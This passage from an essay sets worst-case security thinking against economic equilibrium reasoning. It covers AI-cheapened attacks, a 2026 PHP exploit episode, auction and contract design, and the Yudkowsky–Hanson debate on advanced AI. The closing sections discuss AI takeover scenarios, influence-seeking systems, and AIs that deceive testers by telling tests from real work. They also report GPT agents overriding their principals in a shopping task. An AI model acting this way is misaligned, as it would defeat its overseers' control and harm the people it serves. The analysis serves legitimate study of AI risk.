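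Allodi and colleagues also leave such attackers out of their model, noting that they account for a small fraction of attacks. But a single theft of government secrets or the destruction of a hospital's records may do more harm than a great many stolen passwords. People who might be singled out have good reason to think about their weakest link. For most others, what is profitable for a mass attacker is a better guide to what will happen to them.

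### What AI does to the cost of an attack

In the invented example, a fall in cost from $1 to 5 cents a user turned an attack that nobody would make into one that earns $150,000. As the cost falls from $1 to 21 cents, nothing happens to the 100 vulnerable people, and they might reasonably conclude that their habits are safe, but as soon as it drops below 20 cents, robbing all of them becomes profitable.

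AI could cause such falls, because it can do the work on each target that used to need a person. In *LLMs Unlock New Paths to Monetizing Exploits*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that language models will let criminals tailor attacks to each victim. A criminal could search programs with a few thousand users for easy flaws, which was not worth a human expert's time. Ransomware could read the files on each machine and set its demand accordingly. To test the second idea, they ran a model over the public emails of Enron, the failed energy company. Without human help, it found material that a blackmailer could use, including evidence of an affair. They judged some of their attacks too expensive to use widely in 2025, but expected the incentive to grow as models became cheaper.

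A small experiment from late 2024 provides some direct evidence on phishing. Fred Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to 101 people. About 12% clicked the link in an ordinary phishing message, compared with 54% for personal messages that a model had researched and written, and 54% for messages by human experts. Experts need time to write to each person, which is why Herley classed this sort of phishing as non-scalable. If a model can match the experts for a few cents, this sort of phishing becomes scalable.

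The same change would undermine the findings on old exploits. Allodi and colleagues note that the all-powerful attacker of traditional security, who uses every flaw, is a special case of their model in which new exploits cost nothing. The economic argument and the worst-case argument would then lead to the same advice.

Costs have not fallen that far. Cheaper exploits don't help a thief who has too few money mules, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. The best test so far came in October 2026, when both sides were using AI.

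### PHP2Shell

An estimated 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit it found two critical flaws, soon known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Word of the flaws got out before the fixes were ready. Tsai (2026) collected some of the early reactions in *PHP2Shell*. The security company Malwarebytes passed on warnings that sites should consider going offline until they could update, and PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard wrote that updating was the only real protection.

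The PHP team released the fixes on 21 October. Kerner (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell explained* that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, and that organisations around the world hurried to update.

Attackers had started earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports that mass activity began shortly after the release. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 23 October the operators of a large network of hijacked devices were also trying to exploit the flaws, but that nobody had confirmed a successful break-in.

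Three days later, attackers had made many more attempts, still with few results. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that one laboratory's sensors and decoy servers had received more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoys he had set up to be easy to attack. Another security firm withdrew its statement that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

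The most serious known case was the work of an attacker who did not seem to want money. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes a campaign that the company attributes to a Chinese group. As Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, tells it, the attackers used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find about 19,000 firewalls. They cut the list to about 5,000, then kept only those in four countries that ran versions they could attack, which left 240. They broke into 24 and concentrated on two that belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. (Dream's own count is slightly higher, at 25 servers.)

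This was the selection problem from Herley's model, and the attackers solved most of it with a search engine, because a firewall's version and location are much easier to observe than a person's willingness to pay. They also had AI tools installed. Dream Research thought the style of their scripts suggested AI had helped write them, but had no direct evidence, so we can't tell from this case how much AI saved them.

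Greig also reported on 29 October that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful uses of the flaws. That is very few for flaws in software that most websites use.

The flaw was nearly everywhere, but attacks on it did not scale. Updating probably explains part of this, but not all of it. Two weeks after the fixes came out, Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) put the number of servers that still lacked them at nearly 30 million. A better explanation for those servers is the work each attack required. According to Greig, dozens of experts had said that attackers would usually have to adapt the exploit to each target, and the group that attacked the firewalls had prepared separate settings for different versions.

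One reason they did not is a defence called address space layout randomisation, or ASLR, which loads parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory. Years earlier, Herley had given it as an example of a measure that turns scalable attacks into non-scalable ones. In this case it was a weak defence. Researchers had found a way round it by 23 October, and SC Media UK reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had an exploit that its chief executive said worked on standard configurations with ASLR switched on. The firm kept the exploit private. If someone had published a similar one, attacking each of the remaining servers could have become much easier within a day.

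The danger was still not over in November. Arghire (2026) reported a related flaw on 23 November in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

The lack of a disaster does little to settle that. Suppose an observer thought the chance of mass attacks in a given month was equally likely to be 30% or 1%. A quiet month has a probability of 70% in the first case and 99% in the second. After seeing one, the observer should still give the 30% estimate a probability of 0.70/(0.70 + 0.99), or about 41%.

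A site's owner had to decide before knowing any of this. If closing for a few hours cost $5,000 and a break-in would have cost $500,000, closing was worth it as long as it cut the chance of a break-in by more than one percentage point. Closing seems a reasonable bet for a large site in the week of the leak, but it would have been a poor one for a hobby site with nothing worth stealing and a recent backup.

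Herley's complaint applies to the alarm as well, since the people who raised it can say that attacks would have proved them right and that the lack of attacks proves the updates worked. If the servers that nobody updated stay unharmed for long enough, that will count against the more alarming estimates. But someone has to look inside those servers to check, because on 22 of the 24 firewalls the attackers did nothing except leave themselves a way back in.

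## Auctions: designs that depend on what bidders believe

Economists who design auctions count on bidders to weigh gains against costs, much as Herley's internet criminals do, but the economists also write the rules. They look for rules under which bidders who pursue their own interests will do what the seller wants. The resulting designs can be very precise, but some fail if the seller has one probability slightly wrong.

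### Myerson's auction

Suppose a seller has one object and two buyers. Each buyer knows what the object is worth to them. The seller knows only that each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the two values are independent. If she could see both values, she would charge the buyer with the higher value that full amount and earn 2/3 on average. She can't earn this by asking the buyers for their values, because both would understate them.

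In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other bidder's bid. A buyer's own bid therefore affects whether they win but not what they pay. If a buyer who values the object at 0.7 bids 0.6, they miss a profitable purchase whenever the other bid is between 0.6 and 0.7. If they bid 0.8, the only difference is that they sometimes win at a price above 0.7. Each buyer may as well bid their true value, whatever they believe about the other. The seller earns the lower of the two values, which is 1/3 on average.

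Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, worked out how a seller can earn the highest average revenue that any auction allows. With these two buyers, she can do it by adding a reserve price of 1/2 to the second-price auction. With probability 1/4 both values are below the reserve and nobody buys. With probability 1/2 exactly one value is above it, and that buyer pays 1/2. With probability 1/4 both are above it, and the winner pays the lower value, which in this case averages 2/3. Her expected revenue is

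1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12,

or about 0.417.

To see why 1/2 is the best reserve, suppose she raises a reserve of *r* by a tiny amount δ. She earns δ more whenever exactly one buyer's value is above the reserve, which has probability 2r(1 − r). But she loses a sale at price *r* whenever the higher value falls between *r* and *r* + δ, which has probability about 2rδ. The expected gain, 2r(1 − r)δ, equals the expected loss, 2r²δ, when r = 1/2.

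The reserve price depends on the seller's prior. If the buyers' values really lay between 0 and 1/2, she would never sell anything. The bidding is much less sensitive to wrong beliefs, because the buyers don't need to know anything about each other.

### A bet that takes the whole surplus

*Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Brooks and Du, 2025) retells Myerson's story of how he came to study independent values. In the late 1970s, he ran three small examples on a computer. In two of them, the buyers' values were correlated, so each buyer's value was a clue to the other's, and the seller earned as much as if she had known the values. In the third, the values were independent, and the seller earned less than if she had known them. Myerson built his theory on independent values and put a correlated example at the end of his paper, where it led to what he called a "very strange auction".

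The economist Gabriel Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, gives a simple version. With probability 1/2 the two values are independent, as before. With probability 1/2 the buyers have exactly the same value, again anywhere between 0 and 1. Neither buyer knows which is the case. A seller who could see the values would earn

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12,

or about 0.583.

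The seller can earn all of this without seeing them. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a coin toss settles ties. To take part, each bidder must also accept a side bet, which pays the bidder 1 from the seller if the two bids are identical and costs the bidder 1, paid to the seller, if they differ.

Two independent values have no chance of matching exactly, so honest bids match only when the buyers share a value. An honest bidder therefore wins the bet half the time and, on average, breaks even on it. They also pay exactly what the object is worth to them, so they break even overall and have no reason to stay out of the auction.

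Lying costs far more than it brings in. Suppose a buyer with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4. The other buyer bids less than 0.4 with probability 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the first buyer then makes a profit of 0.4, so the expected profit is 0.08. But the two bids can no longer match, so the first buyer is certain to lose 1 on the bet.

Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out exactly when a seller can do as well as if she knew each bidder's value. Economists later found that, under their assumptions, she can do so in nearly every case where values are correlated. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, showed that such results depend on which priors are allowed. The earlier work used a set of priors that excludes some mixtures of its members, so a seller who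 is unsure between two priors in the set and averages them may end up with a prior outside it.

Carroll stresses that none of these economists proposed side bets for practical use. Crémer and McLean were commenting on how economists build models. If the best auction in a model is one that no sensible seller would run, the model needs another assumption.

### When the odds are slightly wrong

Suppose the true chance that the buyers share a value is 0.4, and the buyers know it although the seller doesn't. An honest bidder now expects 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 from the bet and nothing from the object. Lying is worse still. Both buyers stay out and the seller earns nothing. With a plain second-price auction and no reserve, she would have earned

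0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.40.

An error in the other direction is also expensive for the seller. If the true chance is 0.6, both buyers join, and each expects to win 0.2 on the bet. On average, the seller collects about 0.567 for the object and pays the two buyers a total of 0.4 on the bet.

| True chance of a shared value | Side-bet auction | Second-price, no reserve | Second-price, reserve of 1/2 |
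|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.396 |
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.433 | 0.392 |

The last column shows revenue from Myerson's auction, which assumes that bidders' values are independent. That assumption is badly wrong in every row, yet revenue is never more than 0.025 below the 0.417 expected under independence.

Sellers can often protect themselves against small errors at little cost. Carroll describes an example from Madarász and Prat in which a buyer's value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The best price is 2, which earns 4/3 on average. If the middle value is actually 1.99, a buyer with that value won't buy at 2, and average revenue halves to 2/3. A price of 1.9 would earn about 1.27 on average in either case.

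The seller with the side bet can try something similar. Suppose she cuts the stake from 1 to 0.2 and pays each bidder 0.04 for taking part. If the true chance is 0.4, honest bidders break even and she earns 0.60. If it is 0.5, she earns about 0.50. Either way she earns more than in the plain auction, so an error in this one probability need not ruin her if she plans for it.

She has still planned for only one kind of error. Suppose that buyers who are assumed to share a value actually differ slightly, with one at 0.700 and the other at 0.701. Honest bids then never match, so every honest bidder loses the whole stake, which a payment of 0.04 does not make up for. The same difference would hardly change revenue from the plain auction. The seL4 proof had a similar limit, because its model left out hardware timing.

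Someone with a security mindset might find a worse flaw, even when the seller has the odds right. If both buyers bid 0 whatever their values, the bids match, so the seller pays each of them 1 and gives the object away, which costs the seller 2. This is also an equilibrium, because a buyer who alone changed their bid would lose the bet and gain nothing overall. Brooks and Du point out that economists usually assume the designer can steer people to the equilibrium the designer prefers.

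Real bidders may also dislike risk or be unable to cover a large loss. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites an earlier result that either condition alone prevents the seller from taking the whole surplus.

### Economists borrow the worst case

Auction designers often call their distrust of such finely tuned rules the "Wilson doctrine", after Robert Wilson, who objected to them in 1987. Wilson told Carroll that he agreed with the doctrine in spirit but was surprised to be credited with it. For a long time it was mostly a matter of taste, but more recently economists have tried to derive simple rules from an explicit worst-case standard.

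In 2007 Chung and Ely considered a seller who has a prior about the buyers' values but no idea what the buyers believe about each other. She judges each auction by its average revenue under the buyer beliefs that make that revenue lowest. Chung and Ely showed that, under a technical condition on her prior, she can do no better than the best auction in which bidding truthfully is best for each buyer whatever the others do. The result can fail without that condition, and they gave an example in which, whatever beliefs the seller assumes the buyers have, some auction with side bets earns more.

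*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) applies a worst-case standard to workers' pay. An owner hires a worker whose effort she can't observe, so she can base pay only on output. The textbook contract depends on how likely each level of output is with and without effort, and can be very complicated. In practice, many contracts are linear, meaning they pay a fixed share of output, as sales commissions do.

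In Carroll's model, the owner knows some of the things the worker could do, but there may be others she has never thought of. She doesn't assign probabilities to these and judges a contract by the lowest average profit it could give her. Suppose she offers the worker a third of output and knows of one way of working that produces 1,800 and costs the worker 200 in effort. The worker would be paid 600 and come out 400 ahead. Any other method the worker prefers must also leave them with at least 400, so their average pay must be at least 400. The owner always gets twice what the worker is paid, so she is sure of at least 800 on average.

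A bonus gives her much weaker protection. Suppose she pays 600 for any output of at least 1,000. If the worker uses the method she knows, both of them do exactly as well as before. But if there is an effortless way to produce exactly 1,000, the worker will use it, because they still get the 600, and the owner will be left with 400.

Carroll proved that no contract guarantees the owner more than the best linear one. If the known method has average output *Y* and costs the worker *c*, the best share to give the worker is √(c/Y), which guarantees the owner (√Y − √c)². With an output of 1,800 and a cost of 200, the best share is one third, which guarantees 800. A quarter would guarantee 750 and a half would guarantee 700.

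This is because the owner knows little about what the worker will do, except that the worker will not accept less than they could get from the known method. A fixed share turns this minimum for the worker into a minimum for the owner. Under other contracts, the worker may be able to do well in ways that leave the owner with less.

This worst case also has a threat model. Carroll assumes that the owner can't fine the worker, that both care only about averages, and that they agree on how likely each outcome of a given method is, even though the owner has no idea which methods exist. He says the model does not suit cases where the worker might be able to steal all the output, because then no contract guarantees the owner anything. Anderson's bank clerk, who issued himself a card for a customer's account, would be outside the model.

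Carroll compared only contracts that the owner fixes in advance, which left a gap in the theorem. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) fills it by showing that the owner can improve her guarantee, sometimes enormously, by choosing the contract at random. Every contract she might offer is still linear, but the share varies. Randomizing helps only if the worker's options are settled before she draws the contract. A random encryption key protects its owner for much the same reason, since the attacker has to choose a method without knowing the key.

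People sometimes object to these models because few employers consciously maximise a worst case. Carroll replies that few employers maximise an average over a complete set of probabilities either. He thinks real decisions lie somewhere in between, where they are hard to model. On this view, his theorem may help explain why linear contracts are common, but it doesn't show that anyone chose them to maximise a worst case.

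### The case for the worst case, and against it

Brooks and Du defend worst-case design because it produces "portable" rules, meaning rules that keep working when conditions change. An auction house may need this because it may use the same rules for decades, with bidders who know different things each time. The argument has little to do with pessimism. Brooks and Du judge a set of rules by its guarantee, the lowest average payoff the designer could get across all the patterns of private information and all the equilibria that they allow.

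Their other argument is about simplicity. Myerson's three examples suggested that the hardest conditions for a seller are not the most complicated ones. When buyers know a lot about each other, the seller can use that knowledge against them with side bets. She does worst when each buyer's information mainly helps them decide how hard to bargain. Brooks and Du report that, across a very wide range of problems, every problem has a worst case with this orderly structure, and some rules with the best guarantee share it. The alternative would be a single grand auction with options for every possible pattern of beliefs, and they doubt that any human bidder could play it as intended.

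The approach has also led to new designs. One, the "proportional auction", is for selling something worth the same unknown amount to every bidder, such as a block of shares. Each bidder gets shares in proportion to their bid. As the number of bidders grows, the seller's guaranteed revenue approaches the full average value of the shares, whatever the bidders know. A first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, has no such guarantee.

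Brooks and Du then raise an objection to their own method. Suppose one design always earns 1, and another earns 2 in every condition except one, where it earns 0. The worst-case standard picks the first. But the second has the higher average if the bad condition's probability is below 1/2, and that condition may be one that nobody expects. They recommend asking whether the particular worst case that a design protects against is plausible. This is sensible advice, but it requires the judgements about probability that the method was supposed to avoid.

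One of their examples shows that the worst case can also be too bad to distinguish good designs from useless ones, as with rules for managing computer memory. An object is worth either 0 or 30 to its owner, with equal probability, and always 10 more than that to a possible buyer. Both people know that a sale would create 10 of value. Yet under some patterns of private information, almost no trade takes place, whatever the rules, unless an outsider puts in money. The best possible guarantee is therefore zero, and even rules that forbid trade achieve it.

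They also admit that they can't define simplicity. A structure that is easy for an economist to analyse may baffle bidders, and there is little reason to expect baffled bidders to reach an equilibrium. The guarantee would then fail, since it covers only equilibria. Carroll is more doubtful that robustness and simplicity go together. People often make contracts robust by listing every contingency they can imagine, which can make them hard to read, as with software licences.

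### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists have borrowed from economics too. Engineers who run a large network can't tell every user which route to take, so they need to predict what users will do when left alone. Many researchers assume, as economists do, that users will settle into an equilibrium, and then ask how bad that equilibrium could be. The "price of anarchy" is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that a planner could achieve by directing every user.

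*An Algorithmic Game Theory Primer* (Roughgarden, 2008) uses an example named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which can be pictured as two roads between the same towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everyone takes it and everyone spends an hour.

If a planner sent half the drivers each way, those on the wide road would still take an hour and the others would take half an hour. The average would be

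1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

of an hour. This is the lowest possible average, so the price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. The planner's arrangement is not an equilibrium. Any driver on the wide road could save half an hour by switching, and would ignore the small delay this caused to everyone else.

The same ratio is a general limit. In any network where delay on each road rises in a straight line with traffic, total delay under selfish routing is at most 4/3 of the minimum, however many roads and destinations there are. This worst case is mild enough to be useful, because the operator can conclude that directing every user could cut total delay by at most a quarter.

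With steeper delays the limit is much higher. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, it stays fast until it is nearly full and then slows sharply. Everyone still ends up spending an hour on it, but the best arrangement averages about 0.28 hours, a ratio of 3.5. Spare capacity helps. For a standard model of queues on a network, Roughgarden gives a limit of

1/2 × (1 + 1/√β),

where β is the fraction of capacity that remains unused on every link at equilibrium. With 10% to spare, selfish routing costs at most about 2.1 times the minimum.

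When a game has several equilibria, it matters a great deal which one the analyst uses. Suppose ten firms need a connection and can share either of two cables, splitting the price equally among the users. One cable costs 1.01 and the other costs 9.90. If all ten use the expensive cable, each pays 0.99. A firm that switched to the cheap one alone would pay 1.01, so nobody switches, and together they pay almost ten times what they need to. Sharing the cheap cable is also an equilibrium, and it costs each firm about 0.10. The ratio of the total cost in the best equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost is called the "price of stability", and here it is 1. This ratio is more useful to someone who can suggest a starting point to the firms, while an operator without that influence has more reason to worry about the price of anarchy.

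Computer scientists have also questioned whether people would find an equilibrium. In some routing games, drivers who keep switching to their best route can take an exponentially long time to settle. Roughgarden reports that similar limits on how bad the overall outcome can be hold for some games, including these traffic networks, even if the players never settle. The limits in these examples assume that every driver wants a short journey, so they do not cover a driver who sets out to cause a jam. Other researchers have begun to add malicious players to such models.

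## The Yudkowsky–Hanson dispute over advanced AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson have disagreed about advanced AI since 2008, when they shared a blog. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about misaligned AI. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. They first argued about "foom", the idea that a single AI system could improve itself quickly enough to take over the world within days. Hanson thought this unlikely, because economic growth has nearly always come from many small innovations in many places.

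Both later made more general arguments, Yudkowsky's from computer security and Hanson's from economics. Together, these arguments are the clearest example of worst-case security reasoning and equilibrium reasoning being applied to the same dispute about AI.

### Relying on fewer assumptions

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, a security professional named Coral explains her work to Amber, a philanthropist. Coral splits the security mindset into two skills. The first, which she calls "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking them. The second, which is harder and rarer, is finding the assumptions on which a system's safety depends and redesigning the system so that it needs fewer of them.

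Her example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the file and hides the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password. The computer can check what a user types against the hash but cannot turn the hash back into the password, so it matters much less whether anyone can read the file.

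Amber wonders whether two hidden keys would be safer than one, and Coral asks why not seven. Suppose an attacker has one chance in ten of finding each key. If those chances were independent, the attacker would find all seven one time in ten million. But if there is also a 5% chance that a bug exposes the whole disk, the attacker succeeds about 5% of the time, and an eighth key would make no difference.

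Coral separates accidents from attacks much as Anderson and Needham did. If 10^100 of a program's 10^2400 possible inputs make it misbehave, a random input has one chance in 10^2300 of revealing the flaw, but someone who understands the program may be able to find it.

Yudkowsky adds that the search matters more than the malice. Anything that selects strongly for unusual states can find flaws like these, and he thinks a powerful AI pursuing a goal could do it without meaning any harm. (Whether today's training methods produce such a search is a separate dispute.)

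Yudkowsky once discussed this with someone who doubted that an AI would gain power very quickly. He replied that a designer shouldn't have to guess whether it would. In his view, the system should stop once it has improved by more than a set amount and wait for a programmer to check it. It should also use only methods that an operator has approved, so that nobody has to notice a bad one in time to forbid it.

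Felten gave the same advice about donotreply.com, and the MIRI dialogue quotes him at length. The advice is harder to follow with AI, because a system that keeps stopping for approval is slower than one that doesn't, and a competitor may decide not to wait. It also doesn't include a method for building an AI that reliably stops. Yudkowsky accepts that the safeguard might fail, but he would rather have that problem than a system that does harm even when it works as designed.

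### The logistic success curve

*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017) continues the conversation. Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. When Amber worries that people could trick the drones into giving away money, he says that of course nobody will program them to do that. Amber asks Coral to give him tips, because raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot.

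Coral answers that effort tends to multiply the odds of success rather than add percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which raises his chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement would raise a project's 15% chance to about 47%. Plotted against the logarithm of the odds, the chance of success forms an S-shaped logistic curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

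The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show where on the curve a project starts. Yudkowsky puts Topaz at the flat end because he believes nobody can add security to a finished system and very few people have the skill to build it in from the start. Someone who thinks AI companies begin at 15% could accept the same curve and conclude that modest improvements are well worth making.

Coral also says that a careful project in new territory takes at least 50% longer than a careless one or two years longer, whichever is less. A careless team could therefore finish in two years when a careful one needs three. If the careful team finds a faster method, the careless team can copy it and skip the checks. This is equilibrium reasoning, and it implies that competition is dangerous. A reader commenting under the dialogue added that if several groups are racing to build AI, and some believe the first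 to finish will dominate, the winner's AI is likely to be insecure.

Another commenter, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, made the economist's objection. Thieves already have most people's card details, yet hardly anyone loses much money. Companies lose a small part of their income to fraud and buy the protection that seems worth its price. The commenter wrote that if the security experts were right, the world's financial system would be about to collapse.

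Florêncio and Herley had explained that many security weaknesses go unexploited because mass attackers need a profit. Yudkowsky would accept much of this. Coral, a character in his dialogues on security, says that if software can't destroy anything important when it fails, fixing bugs as they appear is probably the better use of resources. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about whether advanced AI is that sort of product.

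### Hanson's case for lawful competition

Hanson set out his view in an essay for Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He was responding to a petition for a six-month pause in AI research and to Yudkowsky's call in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide shutdown.

Hanson thinks the most likely future is "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs and the best ones in each field have competitors of similar ability. Customers choose the systems that do what they want. When an AI misbehaves, the organisation that made it and the customers who use it suffer most of the harm, so both have good reason to test it, including in unusual situations. The worst failures resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from a firm's owners. They are serious for the people involved, but usually don't threaten anyone else.

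Hanson allows for the possibility of a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies seizes everyone else's property and most humans might die. But he points out that working adults could already kill all the retirees and take their savings. He says economists explain why this doesn't happen more by legal punishment and social disapproval than by kindness and morality. Many people would emphasize kindness and morality, and would worry that AIs may lack both. The members of a coalition also have to fear that a successful revolution would make a second one easier, and that some of them would be its victims.

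Hanson's argument depends on AIs expecting that a seizure of power would go badly for them, not on their caring about people.

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thought that useful work on future problems usually begins when there are concrete designs to study. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of preventing nuclear war or social media addiction. Those people would have known too little to be useful, and anything they spent would have been unavailable to people who knew more.

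Hanson accepted one exception. If powerful AI appeared suddenly in one place and nobody could influence it afterwards, people would have to prepare beforehand. He therefore cares a great deal about how "lumpy" progress is. Suppose the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If it comes from a single unpredictable breakthrough, the chance of it arriving next year is half a percent, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to justify acting now. If it needs many small advances, it might take 200 years, give or take 10%, and the chance of it arriving next year is practically zero.

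Hanson found the second pattern much more plausible. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations, and the performance of the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He still wanted somebody to keep asking whether the time had come to work on AI risk. He thought a dozen people might be enough, or a hundred if their work was interesting for other reasons. He also worried that early alarms would lead the public to ignore later ones.

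### Do smarter agents take more?

In 2019 Hanson also argued with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a catastrophe that did not depend on foom. Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as higher profits or fewer complaints to the police, than the things they care about. Institutions could look successful for years while serving people worse and worse. Training could also favour systems that seek influence for themselves, and eventually so many of these might fail at once that people could not recover.

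In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) treated this as an agency problem, in which someone pays an agent whose knowledge and actions they can't fully see. The agent can use that advantage to earn extra income, which economists call "agency rents". Hanson expected AIs to earn such rents, but in rough proportion to the value of their work. If AIs did twice as much, their rents would double, and so would the gains to the people they work for.

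Hanson read Christiano as predicting that rents would grow until people were worse off with AI than without it, and he knew of no support for this in the large literature on agency. Economists' models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as smart as they could be, yet the models still yield modest rents. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help to run a kingdom, and argued that it is far from obvious that the child would be worse off with smarter ministers.

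Christiano replied that he hadn't predicted unusually high rents. Ordinary rents could be enough to give AIs a large share of influence over the future. Suppose people own all of an economy worth 100, then AI expands it to 1,000 and AIs come to control 60% of it. People now have 400, four times what they had, but only 40% of the total. They are richer if the world stays peaceful, but would face a much stronger opponent in a later conflict.

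Hanson told AI Impacts that this answer baffled him, because he had thought agency failure was the whole point of the scenario. He said that any large social change can redistribute wealth, and he didn't see why this one would be worse than others or why it called for early work.

Hanson claims that smarter agents are no harder to manage if everything else is equal, but with AI, other things may well change too. He listed several conditions that the literature has found make agents harder to manage, including hidden information, hidden actions, agents who are hard to replace and agents who coordinate easily. A cleverer minister can hide more from a child, and copies of one AI system may coordinate better than any group of ministers.

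Most of these models also assume that the employer knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett pointed out that it is easy to write one without that assumption. For example, an employer rewards an AI for removing carbon dioxide from the air, expecting it to use a known method, but another method would kill everyone, so the reward mistakenly encourages a disaster. Garrett suspected that economists rarely study such cases because the result is so obvious.

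Carroll's model of linear contracts comes closer to Christiano's fear because the owner doesn't know all of the worker's options. Giving the worker a fixed share of output protects the owner, but not if the worker might be able to steal everything.

Phelps and Ranson offered a little direct evidence in a comment under Hanson's post. They reported that AI agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the wishes of the person they worked for in a simple online shopping task. GPT-4, the more capable model, held more rigidly to its earlier training, while GPT-3.5 responded more subtly to what each side knew. This shows that conflicts between AI agents and the people they work for can occur, but results from two 2023 models can't show whether greater ability makes these conflicts worse.

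### Four conditions

Hanson's argument works well for most products, because companies get many attempts, notice their failures, bear the resulting losses and face rivals of similar strength. Advanced AI might not meet all of these conditions.

Suppose each new AI system has a 1% chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one failure in 100 systems is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

This means about one accident per hundred systems, which developers can learn from if the damage is repairable, or a 63% chance of catastrophe if the first failure is permanent. Hanson expects mostly recoverable failures because he expects gradual change. Yudkowsky doubts that success with weaker systems is much evidence about stronger ones. In the MIRI dialogue he writes that an AI which would hurt people if it became powerful enough is already a failed design, even if it is too weak to do so now.

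Developers also have to notice failures before they can learn from them. Coral says companies commonly fix the bugs that ordinary testing reveals but ship products with flaws that only a deliberate search would find. Similarly, the bank whose clerk withdrew a customer's money didn't believe the customer's complaint. Hanson accepts that AIs may deceive people when they can get away with it, but he says the same of humans, which is why employers test for it. An AI that can tell a test from real work would be harder to catch this way.

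A company can lose no more than it is worth, so it may skip precautions that would benefit society. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, and the accident would do $1 trillion of harm to outsiders. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society but only $1 billion to the owners of a $100 billion company, so they will skip it. Hanson anticipated part of this problem and would extend liability law to harms that fall mainly on outsiders, and perhaps require insurance. Courts could also charge extra for small accidents that might easily have been much larger, but none of these measures works after an accident that leaves nobody to sue.

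Deterrence has a similar limit. If an AI would gain 100 by seizing power and lose 200 if it tried and failed, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. When ten rivals are about equally strong, none has a chance near that high. If one becomes much stronger than the rest, or if many copies of a system act together, the same punishment may no longer deter them. Hanson likewise writes in Quillette that any coalition might attempt a grab if it believed it had enough force for the moment. He and Yudkowsky disagree more about whether the balance of power will last than about how deterrence works.

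Rapid economic growth could make all four conditions harder to meet. Hanson told TheBlaze that once human-level AI is as cheap to rent as a human worker, the world economy could double every few months instead of every fifteen years. If it doubled every three months, it would grow about 4,000-fold during a three-year lawsuit. Courts and regulators would have to work far faster than they do now to keep companies careful.

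### Cowen's demand for a model

Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, objected in 2023 to the form of the warnings. People who worried about climate change or Covid had published models that others could inspect and test against data. After some twenty years of talk about AI catastrophe, he said, he could not find one. He invited the people making the argument to write down a model and publish it. (He also asked why market prices showed so little fear.)

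The request for a formal model of AI risk is reasonable, and it is close to what Yudkowsky recommends. Coral tells Amber to write down the "safety-story" behind her belief that a system is secure, then ask whether she has included all its factual assumptions and really believes them. A formal model would make it possible to check the assumptions behind the case against AI in the same way.

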